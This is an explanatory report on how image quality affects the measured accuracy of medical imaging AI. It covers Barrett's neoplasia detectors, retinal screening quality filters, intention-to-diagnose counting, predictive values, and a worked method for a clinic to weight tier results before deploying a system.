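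*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction that needs no diagnoses. The software compares the distribution of scores on a new scanner with the distribution on a familiar one. For example, an image that scores higher than 90% of the new scanner's images gets the score that is higher than 90% of the familiar scanner's scores. This preserves the order of the images, so AUC doesn't change. For mammograms from one unfamiliar scanner, the correction raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from about 130% to 165%. It could be applied with as few as 250 patients from the new scanner.

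In principle, the same method could align a low tier with a high one. But Roschewitz and colleagues assume that disease is about equally common in both sets of images and that AUC has held steady. In routine-image tiers, disease may be more common among patients with poor images, and the correction would wrongly push their scores down. In the Barrett's triplets, disease is equally common in every tier, but AUC fell, so the correction could recover only part of the loss. Changing how an approved medical device produces its results can also require an agreement with regulators.

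### The size of the drop and the level it reaches

The system that loses least between tiers is not always the best for poor images. In the March study, Jong and colleagues also tested each of their three training changes separately. The table lists the AUC for each version.

| Change to the conventional system | High | Moderate | Low | Drop, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 80% | 71% | 12 points |
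| Video frames instead of still images | 87% | 85% | 76% | 11 points |
| Pretraining on endoscopic images | 95% | 89% | 76% | 19 points |
| Hybrid architecture | 84% | 78% | 64% | 20 points |
| All three (the robust system) | 92% | 93% | 85% | 7 points |

The version with endoscopic pretraining has the same AUC in the low tier as the version trained on video frames, and its AUC is 4 points higher in the moderate tier and 8 points higher in the high tier. Its AUC therefore drops more between the high and low tiers, which makes it look much worse if the drop is the only measure. On these figures, a clinic would have no reason to prefer the version trained on video. The two versions could still differ in how many cancers they miss at a given threshold, and neither version's gain over the conventional system in the low tier was statistically significant.

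The drop in AUC from high- to low-quality images is more useful for deciding whether to invest in better images. Moving from low-quality to high-quality frames would raise the pretrained version's AUC by 19 points and the video version's by 11, so a clinic using the pretrained version would gain more from careful cleaning and a steadier view.

The table also shows why it is risky to judge a training change by itself. In the low tier, video frames and pretraining each added 5 points, and the hybrid architecture took away 7. If the effects added up, the robust system would have gained 3 points, but it gained 14. A developer who had tested the architecture only by itself would probably have rejected it. Jong and colleagues suspect that the hybrid network needed more than the roughly 1,000 training images it had. In support of this, the hybrid network with endoscopic pretraining was more robust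 than a system with either change alone.

The video version had about ten times as many training images as the conventional one, which could explain its smaller drop. Jong and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with the same number of video frames as still images, and found a similar trend. The variety of the training images therefore seems to matter more than their number. But adding artificial blur and lighting changes to the training images did not make the system much more robust.

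### Which fault causes the errors

The overall figures for a low tier can hide what went wrong, because different faults can cause opposite errors. In the quality-control study, Jong and colleagues ran CADe 1.0 on 1,513 video frames of varied quality. On the 640 frames that their quality software rejected, CADe 1.0 had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 75%. Its specificity on the frames that passed was also 75%. From these figures alone, a reader would conclude that poor quality leads to missed neoplasia but not to more false alarms.

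The AI's main type of error depended on the fault in the image. Sensitivity was 68% on frames with poor clarity and 64% on frames where the esophagus had collapsed. On frames where the esophagus was poorly cleaned, the main problem was a specificity of 61%. Jong and colleagues suggest that blurred, dark or collapsed views contain too little information for the AI to recognize a lesion, whereas mucus, bubbles and debris add detail that it can mistake for one.

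The overall specificity of 75% does not show this because specificity was higher on the other rejected frames. For example, if a third of the rejected frames without neoplasia were poorly cleaned, specificity on the remaining two thirds must have been about 82%. The result for a low tier therefore depends on which faults the testers included. That may be why CADe 1.0's specificity was 10 points higher in the low tier than in the high tier of the August study's triplets, but no higher on the rejected frames here.

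This also complicates resetting the threshold. With a lower threshold, the model would find more lesions in blurred frames, but it would also raise more false alarms in poorly cleaned ones, where false alarms are already the main problem. The endoscopist also needs a different remedy for each defect, such as rinsing away mucus, inflating a collapsed esophagus or holding the endoscope still.

Testers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each fault. Where possible, they should report images with a single fault separately, because if a frame is blurred and the esophagus is dirty, they can't tell which problem caused an error. Dividing the images this way soon makes the groups small. If the 119 neoplastic frames in the August study's low tier divided evenly among three faults, each group would have about 40 frames, and a sensitivity of 70% would have a 95% confidence interval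 from about 55% to 82%.

### Whether anyone could have read the image

A miss on a poor image is more worrying if a doctor would have found the disease in the same picture. Testers can check this by having doctors read the same images in each tier. If the AI does worse on poor images but the doctors do not, as in the test on degraded mammograms, the images still contain the necessary information, and better training could help the AI use it. If both do worse, the clinic probably needs better images.

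Radiologists have thresholds too. A radiologist who becomes more cautious with blurred scans may call more of them positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Comparing only sensitivity would then exaggerate the radiologist's advantage over the AI. If radiologists give a score instead of a yes or no, testers can compare AUCs or compare sensitivities at the same specificity.

Human results need the same breakdown by tier as the AI's. In *Diagnostic accuracy and reliability of susceptibility map-weighted imaging*, four radiologists read brain MRI scans of patients with uncertain parkinsonian syndromes (disorders with symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease). Their average accuracy was 79.5% on all scans and 81.3% without those they rated poor or very poor. The difference is only 1.8 points because the excluded scans made up about a fifth of the total. Accuracy on those scans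 must have been about 73%, or 8 points lower than on the rest. The radiologists rated quality themselves, so they may have called some scans poor because they found the diagnosis difficult.

For Barrett's neoplasia, the existing comparison with doctors used only images that experts had taken under good conditions. In *A deep learning system for detection of early Barrett's neoplasia* (2023), CADe 1.0 detected neoplasia better than general endoscopists did on these images. That advantage could disappear on poor images if general endoscopists lose much less sensitivity on them than CADe 1.0 does.

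The quality-control study has some indirect evidence that doctors could have seen many of the lesions the AI missed. It included neoplastic cases only if two expert endoscopists judged that a suspicious lesion was visible, so hidden lesions probably don't fully explain the low sensitivity on blurred and collapsed views. But judging that a lesion is visible is easier than finding one during an examination, so this evidence doesn't replace a test with readers who don't know the diagnosis.

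### Whether the label still holds

A tissue diagnosis remains correct however bad the picture is. A diagnosis that somebody made from the poor picture itself may not, and mistakes in it can look like mistakes by the AI. Suppose a low tier has 40 diseased and 160 healthy patients, and the AI's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity 85%. A reader who labels the blurred images gets 10% of each group wrong. The "diseased" group then contains 36 patients with the disease and 16 without. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the reader's, its measured sensitivity is

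(36 × 0.80 + 16 × 0.15) ÷ 52 = 60%.

Errors in the labels alone have lowered the AI's measured sensitivity by 20 points. If the AI and the reader tend to make the same mistakes, the bias can instead make the AI look better than it is.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies AI that outlines lesions on brain scans. It describes a way to divide a drop in performance between changes in how a hospital acquires images and changes in how people annotate them. The method uses Shapley values, which average the effect of changing each factor over every order in which the factors could change. The three images in a matched triplet share a diagnosis, so this method isn't needed to account for differences in diagnosis.

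Labels for a lesion's location are less reliable in poor frames, so Jong and colleagues scored outlines only in the high tier of the August study. The average overlap with the experts' outlines (Dice score) was 0.48 for CADe 1.0 and 0.66 for CADe 2.0. CADe 2.0 was much better at showing where the lesion was in these frames, but the study didn't measure whether that advantage holds in poor ones.

### From tier results to wider claims

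Good results in every tier do not show that a system will work in other hospitals. In the Barrett's competition run by Jaspers and colleagues, the second-placed team's system had an average AUC of 0.95 in the team's own tests on held-out parts of the training data, which came from two hospitals. Its AUC was 0.77 on a separate set with images from more centers. All the images came from the same endoscopy system, so a change of manufacturer cannot explain the drop. *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus*, a 2026 review, describes independent tests on new centers, manufacturers and patient populations as the exception. It mentions a trial at four British hospital trusts that has no results yet.

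A model with a high AUC can still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms when disease is rare. The competition's winner had an AUC of 0.92, but at a realistic disease rate only 3.5% of the images it flagged were neoplastic.

Doctors also don't always act on what the AI detects. In the earlier tests of CADe 1.0, endoscopists who used the system had a sensitivity more than 10% below that of the system alone. Jong and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may ignore very brief detections. In the August study's expert videos, CADe 1.0 had a sensitivity of 87% when a detection had to last one second, but 54% when it had to last four. For CADe 2.0, the figures were 96% and 82%. The steadier detections might make CADe 2.0 more useful to doctors, but nobody has yet published a test of that.

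An AI can flag most lesions without improving detection overall. *Effect of a Computer-Aided Device for Detecting Gastric Neoplasms* (2026) reports a randomized trial that compared stomach examinations with and without AI at 24 hospitals in China. According to *AI system offers no benefit in upper endoscopy, study finds*, the AI flagged every confirmed stomach cancer and 92% of high-grade precancerous lesions, but the trial found no overall benefit in detection. Many of the hospitals were specialist centers with experienced endoscopists, who may have needed little help.

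Colonoscopy has more trials, some of them outside academic hospitals. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) covers a German trial in which AI did not significantly increase the detection of adenomas, which are polyps that can become cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%, but the share with advanced disease only from 11.5% to 12.7%. According to the review, current guidance neither recommends nor rejects routine use, because the evidence on outcomes that matter to patients is very uncertain.

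The table lists which conclusions a tester can draw from tier results and what evidence the others need.

| Conclusion | Do tier results support it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer images of the same lesions make this system miss more of them | Yes, with matched triplets | A confidence interval for the drop that excludes zero |
| One system is better than another on poor images like these | Yes | Results for both systems on the same images, with an interval for the difference |
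| Poor quality explains a drop between routine-image tiers | Only with added evidence | Adjustment for differences between the patients |
| A new threshold would recover some of the loss | Only with added evidence | Scores for every image, and new patients on whom to check the threshold |
| A particular fault causes the errors | Only with added evidence | Fault labels, with sensitivity and specificity for each fault |
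| The image no longer contains enough information | Only with added evidence | Human readers on the same images, and a reference standard that doesn't depend on them |
| The system works in community clinics | No | Images or trials from those clinics |
| It works with another manufacturer's device | No | Images from that device |
| Most of its alarms will be correct where disease is rare | No | A test at a realistic disease rate |
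| Doctors will find more disease with it | No | A study of doctors working with and without the AI |
| Patients will be healthier | No | Trials that follow patients' health |

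## Images too poor to read, and filters that remove them

Below some level of image quality, an AI system may give no result or an unreliable one. Testers need to count these ungradable images separately, because sensitivity and specificity don't account for missing results. Leaving them out makes the AI look more accurate than it will be in a clinic, where the patients still need a diagnosis. A quality filter, software that withholds poor images from the diagnostic AI, can inflate reported accuracy in the same way.

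### Three ways to count a missing result

The usual accuracy table has four cells, for positive and negative results in diseased and healthy patients. *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987) proposed expanding it to six. Here is such a three-by-two table for 1,000 imaginary patients:

| AI result | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 | 80 |
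| Negative | 8 | 720 |
| No result | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The same counts give quite different accuracy figures, depending on what testers do with the third row.

| Analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude patients with no result | 72 ÷ 80 = 90% | 720 ÷ 800 = 90% |
| Count no result as positive and refer the patient | 92 ÷ 100 = 92% | 720 ÷ 900 = 80% |
| Worst case: count every missing result as an error | 72 ÷ 100 = 72% | 720 ÷ 900 = 80% |

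The first analysis estimates how accurate the AI is when it gives an answer. The second describes a screening program that sends everyone without a result to a specialist. This program has the highest sensitivity, but it refers 272 people instead of 152.

The worst case follows the intention-to-diagnose principle, under which testers count everyone the test was meant to diagnose, even if it gave no usable result. *Intention-to-diagnose and distinct research foci in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) compares this to the intention-to-treat principle in drug trials, where researchers count patients in the group they were assigned to even if they stopped taking the drug. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a conservative version, in which a missing result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not.

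The choice of analysis has made a large difference in studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, where calcium deposits can make a section unreadable. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, pooled such studies and found that the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.93 when they included the unreadable results. The positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease, fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

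*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalyzed the 26 studies with a statistical model that treats unreadable results as missing data. Its estimates were close to those obtained by excluding unreadable results. This does not show that exclusion is safe, because the model estimates only how well the scan separates diseased from healthy patients, while the intention-to-diagnose analysis also counts unreadable results as failures.

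The worst case treats a missing result as negative in diseased patients and as positive in healthy ones. No clinic could produce it with one fixed policy, because clinics don't know which patients are diseased, so it is best read as a lower limit. Testers should publish all six counts so that each clinic can calculate the figures for its own policy. They should also separate unreadable images from readable ones with a borderline score, since retaking an image is more likely to help if it was unreadable.

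### Leaving out the people who are hardest to photograph

Excluding unreadable images can hide a lot about an AI's performance, as a study from Liberia shows. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on retinal photographs from a smartphone-based camera at a general outpatient department in Monrovia. The AI found 10 of 11 people with referable retinopathy (moderate or worse) and cleared 1,183 of 1,187 others, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 99.7%.

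These figures cover 1,198 of the 1,589 adults in the study. The researchers excluded 232 people because an eye condition, usually a dense cataract, prevented an adequate photograph, and another 159 because the human graders considered neither eye gradable. The graders used three levels of quality and accepted only the highest, so they rejected even mildly blurred photographs if the macula was hard to see.

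An eye clinic found referable retinopathy in one of the excluded people after dilating their pupils. If that was the only case among the 391 people excluded, referring all of them would lower specificity to 75% (1,183 of 1,577).

There were probably more cases, because people with diabetes were especially likely to have poor photographs. Of the 80 participants who already knew they had diabetes, 28 (35%) had no gradable eye, compared with 12% of the 1,357 participants who remained after the first exclusion. Eight of the other 52 had referable retinopathy. If the 28 had it at the same rate, they would include about four more cases, and the AI would have identified 10 of 15, or 67%. This is a rough estimate from very few patients. Sam and colleagues caution that their accuracy figures do not describe the whole screening pathway.

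Referral helps these patients only if they attend. The team referred 739 people to the eye clinic because of poor photographs or other eye problems, and 218 (29.5%) attended.

### Filters that reject too little or too much

Many retinal AI systems include a quality filter, but its decisions can differ greatly from those of human graders. The table adds a third study to the Indian and Danish ones discussed earlier. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a Google system that had screened more than 600,000 people.

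| Study | Ungradable according to the AI | Ungradable according to human graders |
|---|---|---|
| *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* | 4 of 686 eyes (0.6%) | 50 of 686 eyes (7.3%) |
| Krogh and colleagues | None | 68 photographs (18.6%) |
| Brant and colleagues | 947 of 4,537 photographs (20.9%) | 596 of 4,537 photographs (13.1%) |

In the first study, the AI accepted 46 of the 50 eyes that human graders had rejected, including all 21 with a cataract. The graders had only the photographs, so the study had no diagnosis for these eyes to check the AI's answers against.

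The paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for the AI in detecting retinopathy, and suggests that cataracts may have caused false positives. But the AI flagged only 124 eyes, while the human graders found retinopathy in 189, so its sensitivity can't have been higher than 66%. The published counts fit much better if the two measures were swapped. In that case, the AI missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy and raised almost no false alarms.

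The Danish study can show what happens when the filter fails, because every patient had a second examination with better photographs. The software can return a gray result for insufficient quality, but it never did. Staff had learned to check the photographs themselves, but some relied on the software. The camera also displayed each photograph for only two seconds unless staff reopened it.

The AI called only 4 of the 62 ungradable photographs positive (6%), compared with 41 of the 274 gradable ones (15%). It counts red spots on the retina, which blur can hide, so poor photographs may be more likely to get a negative result. Its specificity was higher on the ungradable photographs (56 of 58, or 97%) than on the gradable ones (89%), but it missed two of the four ungradable photographs with retinopathy.

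When Krogh and colleagues excluded the ungradable photographs to simulate a future filter, sensitivity rose from 74% to 80%. The effect of such a filter on patients would depend on what the practice did for those whose photographs were withheld. If nobody followed them up, the AI would flag 12 of the 19 photographs with retinopathy instead of 14, and sensitivity would fall to 63%. If the practice referred all of these patients, sensitivity would rise to 84%, but specificity would fall from 90% to 73%.

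*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) tested a system in Dominica that normally prompts staff to retake poor photographs. The researchers ran the AI on all the photographs only after screening had ended, so that it could not influence the human grader. As a result, nobody saw the prompts. Among 52 patients whose photographs the grader considered ungradable in both eyes, the AI classified 20 as not referable. With no other check, those 20 would have gone home without an eye examination.

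The researchers counted all 52 ungradable patients as needing referral. The AI's sensitivity was then 77.5% with these patients and 81.4% without them. Automatically referring all 52 would have raised sensitivity to 85%. Specificity would have stayed the same, because the definition makes every ungradable patient a correct referral, even one with a healthy retina. This definition is reasonable for planning appointments, since an ophthalmologist has to see these patients anyway, but it mixes detecting retinopathy with detecting poor photographs.

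In an early deployment in Thailand, Google's AI system for diabetic eye disease required better images than clinics could reliably produce. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes this conflict, based on observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were often working in poor light and photographing dozens of patients an hour. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, and nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye.

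The Google system in India had almost the same rejection rate several years later. Brant and colleagues explain that the filter's threshold was set to favor diagnostic accuracy, and that institutions could in principle adjust it. On gradable photographs, the system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97%. A stricter filter may raise that figure but send more people to ophthalmologists. A buyer who compares systems only on gradable images may therefore choose the one that rejects images from the most patients.

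Better photography can reduce rejections without this trade-off. In the Indian public health program, poor lighting and power problems made 26% of images ungradable. After the team set up darkrooms, reinforced the equipment and made it easier for patients to sit correctly, only 4.4% were ungradable. This probably helped patients more than a stricter filter would have, because few of those the program referred saw a specialist. The team confirmed visits for only 9 of 64, although more than half of the 64 could not be reached by phone.

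### The arithmetic of the Barrett's filter

During an endoscopy, the doctor can film a poorly seen area again within seconds, which makes a filter more attractive. Jong and colleagues put their Barrett's quality filter in front of CADe 1.0, so the AI analyzed only the frames that passed. The filter removed 640 of the 1,513 video frames in the test. The counts of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

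| | All frames | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplastic frames | 956 | 514 | 442 |
| Detected by CADe 1.0 | 786 | 462 | 324 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 90% | 73% |
| Non-dysplastic frames | 557 | 359 | 198 |
| Correctly cleared | 416 | 268 | 148 |
| Specificity | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Sensitivity rose from 82% to 90% without any change to the AI. The filter removed 118 neoplastic frames that the AI had missed and 324 that it had detected. If no more frames are filmed, the AI therefore detects 48% of the original neoplastic frames (462 of 956), down from 82%.

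Repeat filming can make up for this loss if it succeeds often enough. Suppose the endoscopist gets an acceptable new frame for a share r of the removed neoplastic frames, and the AI does as well on the new frames as on the ones the filter kept. The number detected is then

462 + 442 × r × 0.899.

To match the 786 detections without a filter, r has to be about 82%. This break-even share is the sensitivity on the removed images divided by the sensitivity on the kept ones (73.3% ÷ 89.9%). If the endoscopist successfully refilmed every area, the AI would detect 90% of the original total. But some lesions may be in places that are hard to clean or hold steady, and the AI may do worse on those even after refilming.

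The filter removed 46% of the neoplastic frames and 36% of the non-dysplastic ones. The difference may only reflect which frames the researchers selected, since they deliberately included a wide range of quality. The filter could also be misclassifying some signs of disease as poor quality. Testers can check for this with blinded raters, as with the automated labels for prostate MRI.

The loss looks much smaller when counted by patient. Only 2 of the 97 patients lost all their frames, so at least 60 of the 62 neoplasia patients still had a frame for the AI to analyze. However, the study doesn't report a detection rate by patient. A patient could keep several frames and still go undetected if all of those frames show a lesion that the AI tends to miss.

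### Whether feedback leads to a second look

Jong and colleagues acknowledge that withholding frames could lead to missed lesions if the endoscopist doesn't return to the area. They defend the filter because it also gives live feedback. Three bars on the screen show the quality of the view, and the AI starts only when all three are good enough. An endoscopist who sees that the lining is dirty can rinse it and look again. This could help the endoscopist as well as the AI, because neither can find a lesion that is out of view.

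Work on other examinations gives this some support. The researchers cite a system that monitors how fast the doctor withdraws the endoscope during a colonoscopy, which they describe as one of the few AI systems in the field with a clinically relevant benefit. They also cite a study that successfully combined quality control with the detection of early stomach cancer. But they have tested their own filter only on recorded images, so they don't know how endoscopists will respond to it. Doctors might clean more carefully, or they might learn to ignore a warning that appears too often.

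The filter also assesses each frame separately, so it can't detect whether the endoscopist later got a good view of the area in a rejected frame, or never filmed part of the esophagus. Jong and colleagues would like a later version to find these blind spots, but this is difficult because the esophagus has few landmarks and keeps moving.

A useful first test would use complete recordings of ordinary examinations. An expert could mark each lesion and check whether the filter accepted at least one frame that shows it, and whether the AI detected it there. This would measure the filter's harm when endoscopists don't respond to its feedback. To measure the benefit of feedback, researchers would need a trial that randomly assigns patients to examinations with the AI alone or with the AI, filter and feedback. The trial should record how often endoscopists successfully refilm a rejected area, how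 long this takes and how many patients with neoplasia they find. A third group with quality feedback but no AI would show whether better viewing accounts for most of the benefit.

A filter could warn that the view is inadequate while the AI keeps analyzing poor frames. In this test, that would have preserved the 324 detections, but also 50 false alarms on the removed non-dysplastic frames. Specificity was the same on kept and removed frames, so withholding all the poor ones did not lower the rate of false alarms per non-dysplastic frame. A filter might instead withhold only poorly cleaned frames, where false alarms are the main problem.

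### What to report with a filter

Testers should report the rejection rate separately for diseased and healthy patients, and count both the rejected images and the patients left with no usable image. They should also report the rate by patient group. Brant and colleagues found that the Google system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people.

Differences can be much larger in other uses. *Retinograd-AI* describes a quality filter for a type of retinal photograph used in inherited eye disease. The filter rated 39% of images from children under 15 as gradable, compared with 82.5% of those from people aged 30 to 50. The gradable share ranged from 27% to 93% depending on which gene caused the disease. The rejected images may indeed be poor, but an AI system that works only on images that pass the filter would be of little use to many of the children.

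Testers need to report the AI's accuracy on both the kept and the removed images. To measure accuracy on the removed images, they have to run the AI on them and take the diagnosis from another source, such as tissue or a separate eye examination. If the AI is nearly as accurate on the removed images, the filter is discarding useful results. If its sensitivity on them is very low, a negative result could falsely reassure the patient, so the case for withholding it is stronger.

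Testers should report how often a repeat image passes the filter, how many attempts it takes, and what happens to patients for whom every attempt fails. If the clinic refers these patients, the report should also give the share who attend and the number found to have the disease, because counting every referral as a success would overstate how many people the program helps.

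## Using tier results to decide on deployment at a clinic

A clinic can use tier results to estimate how an AI system would perform on its own patients. The clinic needs to know how often each quality tier occurs locally, how common the disease is, and how many missed cases and false alarms it can accept. It should then check the estimate on local cases before anyone relies on the system.

### Step 1: Measure the clinic's tier mix

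The tier mix is the share of a clinic's images that falls in each quality tier. Raters measure it by grading consecutive recent images with the same written criteria the testers used. Homeyer and colleagues recommend collecting images at the point in the workflow where the AI would receive them. If staff retake bad photographs before the AI sees them, the raters should grade the retaken versions. If the AI will read live video, they should grade video frames, not stored stills.

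Grading 300 images from 300 different patients gives each tier's share to within about 6 percentage points. The sample should cover all the clinic's operators and devices. Software can help grade larger samples. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tools developed and tested with data from 39 centers in seven countries. A clinic that uses such tools still has to check that the tools' grades match the test set's tiers.

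The mix of quality tiers can differ between patients with and without the disease. In the EyeQ retinal photographs, about 19% of all images are in the Reject tier, compared with about 55% of images showing proliferative retinopathy. A clinic that applied the overall mix to patients with proliferative retinopathy would badly underestimate how many have poor images. Clinics that see few diseased patients can grade the quality of images from past confirmed cases. If there are too few of those, they can start with the overall mix and then repeat the calculation with a larger share of low-quality images.

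### Step 2: Weight the results by the tier mix

The expected results are weighted averages:

expected sensitivity = sum of (tier's share of diseased patients × sensitivity in that tier)

expected specificity = sum of (tier's share of healthy patients × specificity in that tier).

Suppose that at clinic A 80% of frames are of high quality, 15% moderate and 5% low, with the same mix for frames with and without neoplasia. Using the August 2025 Barrett's results from Jong and colleagues, the expected sensitivity of CADe 2.0 is

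0.80 × 94.1% + 0.15 × 82.4% + 0.05 × 78.2% = 91.6%.

At clinic B, the mix is 20% high, 50% moderate and 30% low.

| | CADe 1.0 sensitivity | CADe 2.0 sensitivity | CADe 1.0 specificity | CADe 2.0 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (80/15/5) | 89% | 92% | 68% | 83% |
| Clinic B (20/50/30) | 74% | 83% | 72% | 85% |

At clinic A, the two versions would find nearly the same number of lesions, so the main reason to choose CADe 2.0 is that it raises fewer false alarms. At clinic B, CADe 2.0 would also detect 9 more of every 100 neoplastic frames.

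These estimates need confidence intervals, which testers can calculate with a bootstrap that resamples patients and repeats the weighting each time. This weighting does not work for AUC.

### When the weighted estimate is wrong

The calculation assumes that the AI does as well on the clinic's low-quality images as on the test set's. If CADe 2.0 found only 50% of the lesions in clinic B's low-quality frames, instead of 78%, its expected sensitivity would be 75% rather than 83%. To check this assumption, a clinic can mix its low-tier images with the test set's and have raters who don't know where each image came from grade them all on a finer scale. If the clinic's images get clearly lower grades, the estimate is probably too high.

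This check requires the testers to share their criteria and some of their images. A clinic would find the August study hard to use because the main article gives no cut-offs for the tiers. The figures for clinics A and B therefore illustrate the method and do not predict results at a real hospital.

The clinic may also see disease at different stages than the test sets contain. Jong and colleagues note that most lesions in their test sets were at an early stage, because doctors refer patients to the academic centers when a lesion is suitable for removal through the endoscope. A clinic that also sees more advanced cancers might get a higher sensitivity, since those are easier to recognize. In example images from the Barrett's competition run by Jaspers and colleagues, all the systems detected the more advanced cancers, but most systems missed the subtlest lesions. If a test report gives results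 by both image quality and disease severity, a clinic can weight the results by both, though some of the groups may be very small.

Weighting can't correct for a device that the test set doesn't include. For example, a hospital without Olympus endoscopes has no results to weight from the August study. The types of fault within a tier also matter. If most of a clinic's poor frames are dirty and most of the test set's are blurred, the clinic may get more false alarms and fewer misses than it expects.

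### Step 3: Work out how many alarms will be correct

With p as the disease rate, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = sensitivity × p ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The next table applies this to 10,000 frames, of which 100 show neoplasia.

| | Missed neoplastic frames (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, CADe 1.0 | 11 | 3,130 | 2.8% |
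| Clinic A, CADe 2.0 | 8 | 1,680 | 5.2% |
| Clinic B, CADe 1.0 | 26 | 2,730 | 2.7% |
| Clinic B, CADe 2.0 | 17 | 1,460 | 5.4% |

Both versions would miss about twice as many neoplastic frames at clinic B as at clinic A. But they would raise fewer false alarms at clinic B, and each version's PPV would be nearly the same at both clinics. Staff who judged the system only by its alarms would not notice that it was missing more lesions.

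The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, helps little either, because at this disease rate it would be 99% for a system that never raised an alarm. CADe 1.0 would reach 99.6% at clinic B while missing a quarter of the neoplastic frames.

The Barrett's competition, RARE25, shows how much PPV depends on the disease rate. On the full test set, where 12% of images were neoplastic, the winner had a PPV of 32% at 90% sensitivity, which implies false alarms on about 27% of the other images. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, 100 neoplastic images and 10,000 others would produce 90 correct alarms and about 2,670 false ones, a PPV of 3.3%. The researchers measured 3.5% at this ratio, so the lower disease rate accounts for nearly all of the fall in PPV. For one alarm in ten to be correct at this ratio, specificity would have to rise from about 73%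 to 92%.

Developers can easily overestimate PPV. One team measured a PPV of about 25% in its own tests on the competition's training data, where 5% of images were neoplastic. That is more than six times what any team achieved at the realistic ratio of 1:100. Jaspers and colleagues obtained the realistic figures by keeping every test image without neoplasia and randomly drawing enough neoplastic images to give that ratio, repeating the draw 1,000 times. A tester can do the same with a clinic's own disease rate, preferably drawing patients instead of images.

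Endoscopists will care more about alarms per examination than per frame. The August study's expert videos included about five ten-second recordings for each patient without neoplasia, and CADe 2.0 raised a false alarm in 26% of these recordings. If every patient had five recordings, the share of patients without neoplasia who had at least one false alarm would be between 26%, if the alarms all fell on the same patients, and 78%, if they occurred independently. If one patient in 100 has neoplasia, roughly 26 to 77 patients would have false alarms for each patient with neoplasia.

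Whether this is acceptable depends on what a false alarm leads to. A second look during an endoscopy may take seconds, but a false alarm in retinal screening can mean a trip to a specialist. Jaspers and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can reduce doctors' trust in the system, add to their mental load and make procedures longer.

### Step 4: Set minimum standards and choose what to do

A clinic should set minimums for the weighted average and for each tier before it sees the results. Suppose clinic A requires a sensitivity of at least 85% on average and 70% in every tier. CADe 1.0 passes on the average (89%) but fails in the low-quality tier (61%). CADe 2.0 meets both requirements.

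A stricter rule would require the lower end of each tier's confidence interval to meet the minimum. Under this rule, the evidence for CADe 2.0 is borderline even at clinic A, because its published interval for the low tier starts at 70%.

The right minimum depends on the AI's role. If an endoscopist examines the whole esophagus anyway, they can still find a lesion the AI misses, unless they have come to rely on the AI. If a retinal screening system sends people home without a human looking at their photographs, nobody is likely to catch its mistakes until the next screening, so the minimum should be higher. Clinics also need a minimum for specificity. CADe 1.0's specificity is lowest in the high tier (67%), so a clinic with excellent images could find that it raises too many false alarms.

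If the system meets every minimum and staff can handle the alarms, the clinic can go on to test it locally. If it fails only on low-quality images, the clinic could restrict it to adequate ones. At clinic B, using CADe 2.0 only on high- and moderate-quality frames would raise its sensitivity from 83% to 86% on the frames it analyzes. But it would then detect only 60% of all neoplastic frames, so the clinic would also need a plan for the rejected frames.

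Improving the images may be a better option. If clinic B could change its image mix to 50% high-quality, 40% moderate and 10% low, expected sensitivity would rise from 74% to 83% for CADe 1.0 and from 83% to 88% for CADe 2.0. For a clinic that already has CADe 1.0, better images would add about as much sensitivity as switching to CADe 2.0, and they should also help the endoscopist. False alarms would increase slightly, since CADe 1.0's specificity would drop from 72% to 70%.

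The clinic should decline the system if it fails on poor images that staff cannot avoid or improve, such as retinal photographs of people with dense cataracts. The clinic should also decline, at least for now, if nobody has tested the system on the clinic's type of imaging device.

### Step 5: Test silently, then monitor

In a silent test, the AI runs on the clinic's live cases but staff don't see its output, so it can't affect anyone's care. This is worth doing even for an authorized product, because developers evaluated many FDA-approved AI devices at only a few sites, as Homeyer and colleagues point out.

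A silent test can show within days whether the number of alarms is as expected, because the comparison needs no diagnoses. At clinic B, CADe 2.0 should flag about 18% of high-quality frames, 17% of moderate ones and 11% of low ones. If it flags 35% of high-quality frames, the clinic should look for a cause, such as a processor setting that sharpens the picture more. But a normal alarm rate doesn't establish that the AI is flagging the right frames.

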